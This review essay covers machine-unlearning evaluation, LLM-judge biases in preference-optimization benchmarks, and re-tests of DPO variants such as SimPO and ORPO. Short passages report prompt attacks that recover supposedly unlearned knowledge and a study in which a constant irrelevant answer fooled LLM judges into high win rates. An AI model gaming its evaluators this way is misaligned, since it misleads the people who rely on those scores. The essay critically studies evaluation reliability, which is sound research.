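Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous information, from a trained model. According to *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), a common standard for unlearning private data is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the data. That requires training a second model, so the paper proposes a statistical test that needs only the unlearned model.

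Whether an unlearning method seems to work can depend on the metric. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) re-tested several leading methods on classifiers. By accuracy, the unlearned models came closer to models retrained without the data to be forgotten, which suggested success. But a comparison of the networks' internal activity showed that the methods had largely failed to change how the networks represented that data.

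*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) lists several earlier studies in which researchers recovered knowledge that had supposedly been removed from language models. But *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that two methods withstood its tests, while a third left knowledge that outsiders could still retrieve. Other defences against misuse have also often proved much weaker under independent testing than originally reported.

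A model can also forget too much. Suppose a model correctly gave Rome as a politician's birthplace, then switched to Paris after training on faulty articles. A method that makes it answer "I don't know" removes the error but doesn't restore the correct answer. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods restore the correct answer and found that some only make the model forget.

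These re-tests often measure more than the original papers did. If a company only wants its chatbot to stop repeating an address in ordinary conversations, a change in the chatbot's answers may be enough, but someone with a legal right to have the address erased could reasonably demand more. Internal activity that still resembles the original model's is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that anyone can extract the address. So a method can pass its developers' test and fail a stricter one without either result being wrong.

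### Why these studies have no meaningful average

| Field | Original claim | Re-test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Steady progress on ImageNet | Recht and colleagues: new images from the same source | Scores 11 to 14 points lower, ranking almost unchanged |
| Image generation | Newer GANs beat the original | Lucic and colleagues: equal tuning budgets | Gains that depended on the dataset and tuning budget |
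| Metric learning | Gains of over 100% on the contrastive loss | Musgrave and colleagues: same network, careful tuning | At most 4 points on three datasets |
| Mathematical reasoning | Gains of 10 to 15% for Open-RS | Hochlehnert and colleagues: same software, several seeds | No significant gain for Open-RS, but a clear one for DeepScaleR |
| Steering | Autoencoder features can control a model's output | Wu and colleagues: comparison with prompting and fine-tuning | Far below both at first, later close to LoRA but still below prompting |
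| Unlearning | Methods remove chosen knowledge | Several teams: stricter tests of answers and internal activity | Changed answers, but knowledge often still present |

The entries in this table measure different things, so they don't support a general rule such as halving every reported gain. The gap between AlexNet and the best ImageNet model grew by 7%, while the Open-RS gains almost disappeared. Steering had no single reported gain to check, because early work had mostly not compared autoencoders with prompting.

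Re-testers also tend to choose fields where the baselines seem weak or the gains implausibly large. Suppose 30 of 100 published gains would vanish under a fair test. Re-testers suspect the right papers fairly often, so they examine 15 of these 30 and only 7 of the other 70. They will find that 15 of 22 gains vanish, or 68%, although the true share is 30%. Their results will overstate how often gains vanish even if every test is correct.

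The choice of model also matters. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting at one layer of the smaller Gemma model (0.633 against 0.698), but well below it at the last layer tested in the larger model (0.401 against 1.072). Most of the steering and reasoning re-tests used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the same gaps may not hold for today's largest models.

Finally, researchers who re-run tests have their own interests. A paper that overturns years of progress attracts more attention than one that confirms it, which can affect how they summarize mixed results. In Lucic and colleagues' study, a newer GAN called WGAN had a better average score than the original on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on handwritten digits. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement for a model called STILL-3, although it gained 6 points on AIME 2024. Neither detail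 overturns the main conclusion, but people who read only the summaries would miss both.

Outsiders can set up a new method badly, just as its developers can neglect the baseline. This may partly explain the low autoencoder scores in AxBench. The researchers who replied work with autoencoders, so they had an interest in the opposite result. But researchers can still report results that differ from what they were looking for. Recht and colleagues, for example, looked for overfitting and reported that the ranking had held.

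A fair estimate of typical shrinkage would need a random sample of papers, chosen before anyone had looked for weaknesses in them. If 15 of 50 such papers failed, the estimated failure rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. None of these studies sampled papers this way. Comparisons within a single field are safer, for example when re-testers train DPO and its variants on the same model and data.

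## What do preference optimization papers measure when they report a win rate?

The judge in a preference optimization paper is usually another language model, so a higher win rate directly shows only that this judge chose the new answers more often. It is evidence that people would prefer those answers, or that they are more honest or safer, only to the extent that the judge's choices match human preferences, honesty or safety. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists ten papers that train models on preferences. By its count, four of them report only results from LLM judges in the main text.

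### Three common tests

Most of these papers use one or more of three tests. The table shows the versions that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 fairly simple instructions | 500 difficult, mostly technical queries | 80 questions in eight categories |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | An older version of GPT-4 | None |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
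| Verdict | Probability that the answer is better | Five-point scale, from much worse to much better | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Final score | Average probability, with or without a length correction | Win rate | Average grade |

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe building Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, then used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. They drew 250 topics at random from those with high scores and took two prompts from each.

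The Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer to a prompt before comparing the two models' answers. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers, because LLM judges often favour one position. A Bradley–Terry model then uses the 1,000 verdicts to give each model $i$ a strength $s_i$, and sets the probability that it beats model $j$ to $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The reward model in the older training method uses the same formula to compare two answers. A model as strong as its opponent has a win rate of 50%, and one whose strength is higher by 1 has a win rate of 73%.

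MT-Bench grades a model's answers without comparing them to another model's, and the grades tend to be close together. Li, Chiang and colleagues counted how many pairs among 20 leading models had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. A tie on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

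### The gain reported for SimPO

SimPO changes the DPO loss in two ways. DPO rewards an answer according to how much training has raised its log-probability above that of the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model and uses $v(y)$, the answer's average log-probability per token. It also requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[v(y_w) - v(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

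Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, while the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected answer is more likely as a whole, but the preferred answer has a higher average log-probability per token, −0.8 against −1.0. With β at 2.5 and γ at 0.3, the loss is −log σ(2.5 × 0.2 − 0.3), or 0.598.

Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because it is close to what guides a model's text generation. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability.

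They tested SimPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model they started once from their own SFT version and once from the developer's finished chat version. The gains over DPO in these four setups ranged from 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The chat version of Llama produced these results:

| Test | Before preference optimization | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
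| AlpacaEval 2, with length correction | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, without length correction | 25.3 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

Meng and colleagues were more careful than many in their comparison, tuning every baseline and warning that earlier papers may have tuned theirs too little. But the ranges they searched allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and only 12 for DPO. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, luck from the extra attempts would explain only about 0.8 points of SimPO's 4.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2. This estimate doesn't include any real improvement DPO might have gained from a wider search.

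SimPO raised the length-corrected win rate by 18.7 points over the starting model and lowered the mathematics score by 18.0. DPO had a similar effect. Meng and colleagues report the loss in an appendix and suggest that the training data, training settings or test prompt format could be responsible. The win rate alone doesn't show the loss in mathematics. A user who wants pleasant answers to everyday questions might accept that loss, but a student who wants help with homework probably wouldn't.

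Later papers can cite such a result as if it held generally. *MDPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as "outperforming DPO and other variant methods significantly" without naming the tests. On the math benchmark GSM8K, SimPO beat DPO by less than a point in two of the four original setups and trailed it by 5 and 7 points in the other two. SimPO's lead in chat is also less certain than this wording suggests, because rivals of DPO have done less well in re-tests with equal tuning.

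### Longer answers and the correction for length

A model can raise its win rate on the original AlpacaEval by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo with its ordinary prompt and with an added instruction to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The same model's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction, 50.0% with no added instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one, a range of 41 points.

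Their correction is a logistic regression. For each prompt, it models the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

$$p = \sigma\left(a + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right)$$

The term $a$ combines the tested model's general advantage over the opponent with its advantage on that instruction. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an answer that is already very long adds little to the length term. The corrected win rate leaves out the length term. If $a$ is −0.4 and the length term is 0.6, the judge prefers the tested model with probability σ(0.2), or 55%, and the corrected value is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

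With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. The correction also moved several open models down the ranking, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited, deliberately or not, from the judge's bias toward long answers.

Correcting for length involves a decision about what should count as quality. An answer may be longer because it repeats itself or because it includes a warning that the other one omits, and the regression adjusts for length the same way in both cases. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes readers want to compare the answers as if they were equally long. The method also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for lists, and creates a new way to cheat. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, a simple version of the correction raised its win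 rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a safeguard that reduced it to 12.2%.

Whether SimPO leads DPO can depend on which score is used. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on the chat version of Llama with better training labels. Both methods then had an uncorrected win rate of 47.5%. With the length correction, SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% because its answers were 11% shorter on average. Someone who values brevity can reasonably count this as an improvement.

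Arena-Hard had no length correction in these experiments. With the chat version of Mistral, a method called CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0%, with answers about 50% longer. On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, CPO trailed SimPO by more than eight points. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers. This is plausible, but they noticed the problem in a case where it counted against their own method, SimPO.

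### Style, errors and sarcasm

Feuer and colleagues studied what else affects the verdicts on Arena-Hard. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that the judge rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, but they did not specify how much each criterion should count. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, and averaged the results from four judges.

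| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style does not prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that likes an answer for its content may also rate its style highly. When Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 ratings from GPT-4o, they found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. The judge was apparently not rating three separate qualities, so we can't tell from its ratings which mattered most.

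A second experiment gives better evidence of cause because it changed the answers directly. The researchers took the highest-scoring model's answers and tested one kind of change at a time across all of them. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8%, shortening the answers by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic by 96%. A score of 50 would fall to 43.5 with the factual errors and to 2 with the sarcasm.

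The changes differed in size, however. In one published example, the inserted error reverses a single line of advice about preparing data in a long plan for building a chatbot, while the sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. A human reader might also penalize the error less, especially if they didn't notice it. The experiment shows that a model can make an error in every answer and keep most of its score, which is worrying if a paper uses that score to claim better accuracy. It doesn't show how judges would treat an answer that was mostly wrong.

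The choice of questions affected the ranking of models less than the opponent and the judge's instructions did. When Feuer and colleagues replaced the technical queries with questions from forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking stayed much the same. The judge may mainly respond to features common to all of a model's answers, such as thoroughness and tone. The ranking could also be stable because models that are good at one subject are often good at others.

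Deliberately deceiving the judge can inflate scores far more. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, while the best verified model at the time had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues constructed the answer without using the benchmarks' own prompts, so keeping those prompts secret would not have stopped them.

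We can infer little about honest papers from this result, because nobody produces such an answer by accident. In the same study, constant answers that only praised themselves had win rates below 1%. But the result does show that a high win rate isn't sufficient proof of a good model. Somebody also has to read a sample of the answers, and in this case reading one would have exposed the problem.

### When similar models label the training pairs and judge the test

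When the judge shares the preferences of the model that labelled the training pairs, the test partly measures how well the trained model has learned those preferences, which is also what the loss function rewards. The bias that *Preference Leakage* measured after DPO was small, but it need not cancel completely when two methods learn from the same pairs. A method that fits the labels more closely will also learn more of the labeller's particular preferences. SimPO's rewards agreed with the labels on unseen pairs more often than DPO's did, so a preference shared by the labeller and the judge could in principle raise SimPO's win rate slightly more. This can happen unintentionally, and a paper that uses only one judge can't rule it out.

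The July 2024 update shows how much the labeller matters. Meng and colleagues first labelled the Llama answers with a small reward model, PairRM, then switched to a stronger one, ArmoRM. The switch raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.0 points for SimPO and 7.9 for DPO. Both gains are larger than SimPO's lead over DPO, which was 4.4 points with PairRM and 5.5 with ArmoRM. The new labels may have been better, closer to GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, or both. Mathematics scores also rose by about 5 points for each method, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

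On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether each tested model's answers are better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on the same five models. Mistral Large received a win rate of 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, 28.2% from Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% from itself. But Mistral Large gave the other models higher win rates too, and all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Self-preference therefore distorts the scores more than the ranking when the models' scores are far apart.

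### What SOS-Bench found

To measure alignment without an LLM judge's preferences, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers. It gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each with SFT on a different dataset, and trained them further with DPO on UltraFeedback. The scores changed by these amounts:

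| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in all three cases, by much more than any score on SOS-Bench. World knowledge fell slightly each time. The changes in instruction following were well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points, and only the Magpie model became clearly safer. Feuer and colleagues also compared five preference optimization methods on the UltraChat model. All five raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved on the SFT model in all three SOS-Bench categories.

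These results are a useful warning, but SOS-Bench is also a self-built benchmark. Its creators chose which tests to include and what each one stands for, and they used the results to support their argument against LLM judges. Most importantly, they use world knowledge to measure honesty, on the grounds that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it, though they admit that honesty involves more than this. A model that has forgotten some facts but says so when asked is arguably more honest than one that knows more and bluffs, yet it would score lower.

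The safety score has a related weakness. Almost half of its items come from BBQ, a bias test whose results correlate with reasoning ability more than those of other bias tests do. The score also includes WMDP, on which a model does better by knowing less about dangerous subjects. The same loss of knowledge could therefore count as less honesty and more safety. The paper also gives two safety scores for the UltraChat model after DPO, 48.5 in one table and 46.8 in another. The score before DPO was 47.9, so DPO improved safety slightly according to the first table but reduced it according to the second.

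### How well judges agree with human votes

The best argument for LLM judges is that they rank models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with the votes on Chatbot Arena for 38 models and found a rank correlation of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 when they corrected for response length. An evaluation costs about $10 and needs no human raters.

Feuer and colleagues also found that, across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench, a collection of tests with verifiable answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.96 and −0.30 to 0.89 respectively. Chatbot Arena's human votes had a correlation of only 0.65 with LiveBench. So Arena-Hard's judge may be reproducing human taste fairly well, including preferences that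 have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

The agreement with human votes also depends on which models researchers compare. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, recalculated it for 23 models, including stronger ones than earlier studies had used. They compared each test's results with Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking and with a version that adjusts the votes for style.

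| Test | Correlation reported at release | Later, ordinary ranking | Later, style-adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, with length correction | 0.98 | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 (0.986 in the abstract) | 0.936 | 0.905 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the benchmarks they examined agree with human votes less than their creators had reported. For AlpacaEval 2, the drop is large with either ranking. For Arena-Hard, the size of the drop depends on which of the original paper's figures is used. The abstract gives a correlation of 98.6%, but the results table gives a rank correlation of 93.2%, which is almost the same as Liu and colleagues' figure for the ordinary ranking.

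They were also promoting a rival benchmark, AlignEval, which measures how well a model judges other models' answers, on the theory that good judges also write good answers. Its better version had a correlation of 0.885 with the style-adjusted ranking, slightly below Arena-Hard's, so their results don't simply favour their own test. More surprisingly, an older test, IFEval, reached 0.919. It needs no LLM judge because it uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions, mostly about format.

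Liu and colleagues suspect that stronger models are harder to rank, which fits an earlier result. When Li, Chiang and colleagues looked at 20 leading models in 2024, the rank correlation for AlpacaEval 2 was 0.919 instead of 0.98. A judge can easily agree with human voters that a frontier model beats a small model from the year before, and every such pair raises the correlation. Models trained with DPO and SimPO are much harder to rank against each other, because both start from the same model and learn from the same data. On the chat version of Llama, their 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlapped, at 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO.

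## How much of the gain over DPO survives equal tuning?

Most of SimPO's gain over DPO disappears on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but its lead was only 0.8 points when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods in one pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B. On Arena-Hard, SimPO still led by 2.5 points, which is within the original range of 1.2 to 7.5, so some of that gain may be real. Other re-tests have produced conflicting results about which variants are good, partly because few of them tuned every method equally.

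### What each loss changes

The losses use three different scores for an answer. DPO and IPO (identity preference optimization) use $s(y)$, the amount by which training has raised the answer's log-probability. SimPO uses $v(y)$, the average log-probability per token. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) turns that average into a typical probability per token, $p(y) = e^{v(y)}$, and uses its log-odds:

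$$o(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

| Method | Loss for one pair | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$ | None |
| IPO | $\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Sets a target for the margin between the answers |
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta[v(y_w) - v(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$ | Drops the reference model, averages over length and adds a required lead γ |
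| ORPO | $-v(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big)$ | Drops the reference model, uses odds and adds a term for imitating the preferred answer |

DPO's loss always falls as the margin widens, but IPO's loss rises once the margin passes a target set by β. The earlier DPO example had a margin of 10. If β is 0.1, IPO's target is 5, so the loss at that margin is (10 − 5)², or 25, and further training pushes the margin back towards 5.

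ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT on the preferred answer so that a model can learn to follow instructions and preferences in a single stage. In the earlier SimPO example, the average log-probabilities were −0.8 and −1.0, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.45 and 0.37. The log-odds differ by 0.34, so the preference term is −log σ(0.34), or 0.54. The SFT term is 0.8. With the weight λ at 1, more than half of ORPO's loss on this pair comes from SFT.

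### Eight methods tuned in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained each model with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and then with each method on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. They tried at least six values of β for every method and usually three or four learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

ORPO needed changes to fit this pipeline. In a preliminary experiment, its original one-stage form scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then trained with only the preference term, the score rose to 24.1, against 23.4 for DPO. The Arena-Hard score rose from 8.4 to 15.3, still below DPO's 17.5. They also multiplied the log-odds by a β, which ORPO normally lacks, and tuning it added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the main experiment.

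The two-stage version gives the cleaner comparison between ORPO's odds and DPO's score, and the two scores do about equally well. People who use ORPO could object that this version is no longer ORPO, since the method's main attraction was skipping the separate SFT stage. That objection is fair when choosing a complete recipe. The original recipe trailed DPO by 8.6 points, but a user might accept that in return for simpler training.

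The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B for the chat tests and Llama 3.2 3B for summaries of Reddit posts. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are further variants.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, best settings | AlpacaEval 2, average of the three best settings | Arena-Hard | Summaries, wins against reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.27 | – | 2.6 | 35.6% |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 91.2% |
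| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 91.4% |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 91.6% |
| ORPO, two-stage | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 92.6% |
| NCA | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 91.4% |
| ASFT, two-stage | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 87.2% |

ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, but its lead over DPO depends on one lucky or unusually good combination of settings. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best combinations, ORPO fell behind DPO, IPO and SimPO. The methods are hard to tell apart on summarization, because seven of the eight won at least 90% of the time and had almost no room to improve.

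The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 were about 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for SimPO's lead over DPO runs from roughly −1.4 to 3 points. The interval includes zero, so SimPO may have no advantage on this test, and it excludes 3.8, the smallest gain that Meng and colleagues reported. For this model, the result therefore contradicts the original gain, though the interval accounts only for the choice of prompts and not for variation between training runs.

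The tuning was more equal than in most papers, but not completely equal. On the 8B model, SimPO got seven training runs, covering seven values of β at a single learning rate, while DPO got 18. SimPO might have done better with a wider search. DPO and IPO might have done better with higher learning rates, because each had its best result at the highest rate tested. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are also the best that each method reached on the test itself, so they include some luck.

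Some differences between well-tuned methods do look real. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. But IPO led SimPO 24.5 to 23.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so the ranking of these two methods on one benchmark didn't predict their ranking on the other.

SimPO's small advantage in chat did not carry over to mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on worked solutions and averaged their accuracy on six mathematics tests, which need no LLM judge. DPO had the highest average at both sizes, scoring 30.2% with seven billion parameters and 32.8% with 14 billion, compared with 28.9% and 31.5% for SimPO. SimPO's best β was 20 for mathematics but only 1 or 2 for chat, so reusing the chat settings would probably have made it look worse.

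### Comparing two answers or scoring each one separately

One difference between the losses did survive tuning at 8B. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise losses, which push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. ASFT, for example, uses the same log-odds as ORPO, but in two separate terms:

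$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, o(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, o(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose β is 1 and a model gives the preferred answer a score of 1 and the rejected answer −1. The pairwise loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13, and the pointwise loss is 0.63. If both scores rise by 2, to 3 and 1, the gap between them stays the same, so the pairwise loss is still 0.13, but the pointwise loss more than doubles, to 1.36. Pointwise training would therefore change the model here, even though the model still ranks the answers correctly and by the same margin.

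On the 8B model, the pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise methods on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points more on Arena-Hard. To test whether this could be chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. The actual division produced the largest difference, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. The result shows a clean separation between these eight existing methods, but they are not a random sample of all possible losses.

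Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a tighter comparison in mathematics. They used the same score throughout, taken from AlphaPO, another variant, and changed only whether the loss used it pairwise or pointwise. On the 14B model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. On the 7B model, the gap was only 0.2 points.

They think pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on adjusting its average score for each prompt. To test this, they trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When average scores in the data did not differ between prompts, every loss was equally accurate. When they did differ, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, while the largest networks had enough capacity to adjust for the differences and still rank the responses. This fits the results for summaries, an easy task on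 which the pointwise methods mostly kept up. On Llama 3.2 3B, which may have been too small for the chat task, the AlpacaEval 2 gap was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057).

So the choice of loss can matter. The pointwise methods lost about as much to DPO as SimPO had originally gained over it.

### Twenty variants with fixed settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared many more variants but did not tune them. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, and the main test was GSM8K, with 1,319 problems of the same kind.

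None of the variants significantly beat DPO, which solved 49.8% of the problems on average. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and its 4.1-point lead over DPO had a p-value of 0.013. That would have been significant in a single comparison, but Li made 19 and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.0026.

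The correction makes it less likely that a variant passes by luck, but it also means this experiment can reliably detect only large gains. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, and with five runs per method, a variant needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but with this much variation, that would take about 80 runs of each method, even without the correction.

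The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Chance may have inflated this lead, but the result is hardly evidence that ORPO and DPO are equal. Four of the 19 comparisons had p-values of 0.021 or lower, two for variants that did better than DPO and two for variants that did worse. If no variant differed from DPO, the expected number of such results would be 0.4. These figures are hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about one point.

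ORPO's lead could come from its imitation term, which trains the model directly on the preferred solutions. In a related experiment with the same model, Li found that plain SFT on correct solutions reached 54.4%, ahead of DPO and three other preference methods. ORPO scored almost the same as SFT. Its advantage may therefore be specific to tasks where imitating a correct solution works well. Even in mathematics the advantage isn't general, since Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, found that DPO did better than ORPO when they trained Falcon2-11B on correct and corrupted reasoning steps.

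A software bug makes Li's results harder to interpret. The training code did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs that should have differed were identical. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. Li found and disclosed the bug, then retrained five of the methods. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the five methods ranked in the same order.

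The experiment with 20 variants is less clear. Li reports that 12 of them ended with identical training losses for all five seeds, which suggests the same bug. Yet the results table shows a spread of test scores for every variant. The model always chose its most likely next word during testing, so identical models should have received identical scores. Until somebody explains this spread, the p-values based on it deserve caution.

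### Why SimPO came last and then first

Li's most surprising result is that SimPO was the worst of the five retrained methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at seven billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the fixed settings and the scoring rule are at least as plausible.

Li set SimPO's β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, Meng and colleagues recommend a γ half the size of β, whereas Li's γ is five times β. The ratio of γ to β sets the lead at which SimPO treats the two answers as adequately separated. At a ratio of 0.5, the preferred answer's typical token has to be 1.6 times ($e^{0.5}$) as probable as the rejected answer's, compared with 148 times ($e^{5}$) at a ratio of 5. Hardly any pair of sensible answers will differ by a factor of 148, so training with Li's settings keeps pushing the answers apart long after the model ranks them correctly.

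Li describes the settings for the 20 variants as published defaults, and argues that tuning probably wouldn't have changed the overall conclusion. That is doubtful for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues got SimPO's best results in mathematics with a β 200 times as large, which put it within about 1.3 points of DPO. Li's result at 1.5 billion parameters shows that SimPO can do badly with unsuitable settings, but it is little evidence of how good SimPO's loss is.

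The success at seven billion parameters depends on how answers are scored. Li's main scores count an answer only if it appears in a prescribed format. Li also reports scores under a lenient rule that accepts the answer anywhere in the text.

| Method, 7B model | Prescribed format | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82% | 80.97% |
| DPO | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| IPO | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| KTO, which needs no pairs | 80.21% | 82.49% |
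| SFT | 76.42% | 80.29% |

Under the lenient rule, SimPO drops from first place to fourth and DPO leads. A lower score under a lenient rule is odd, but the SimPO model may have kept writing after its answer, so that the rule picked up a later number. Li takes the difference as a sign that SimPO teaches good formatting, which is useful if another program has to read the answers. The difference doesn't show that SimPO made the model better at mathematics than DPO did.

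Even in the prescribed format, SimPO's lead over DPO is only 2.0 points. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points if the errors are independent. Li ran two seeds at this size, but the bug made their results identical, so the comparison has only one distinct run per method. On MATH, a harder test that Li used only at 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO beat DPO by 0.2 points, and all five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

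### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave every method the same tuning budget. They report comparing 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with two billion parameters. For each algorithm, they tried all 27 combinations of three values for three settings. They chose which settings to vary after consulting the methods' original developers, which addresses a common complaint that outsiders running re-tests don't know how to set up a method.

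They then measured how often each tuned model beat the SFT model it started from. These are the win rates according to the smaller of their two scoring models:

| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 67% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% |
| GPO, a generalization of DPO and IPO | 61% | 46% |
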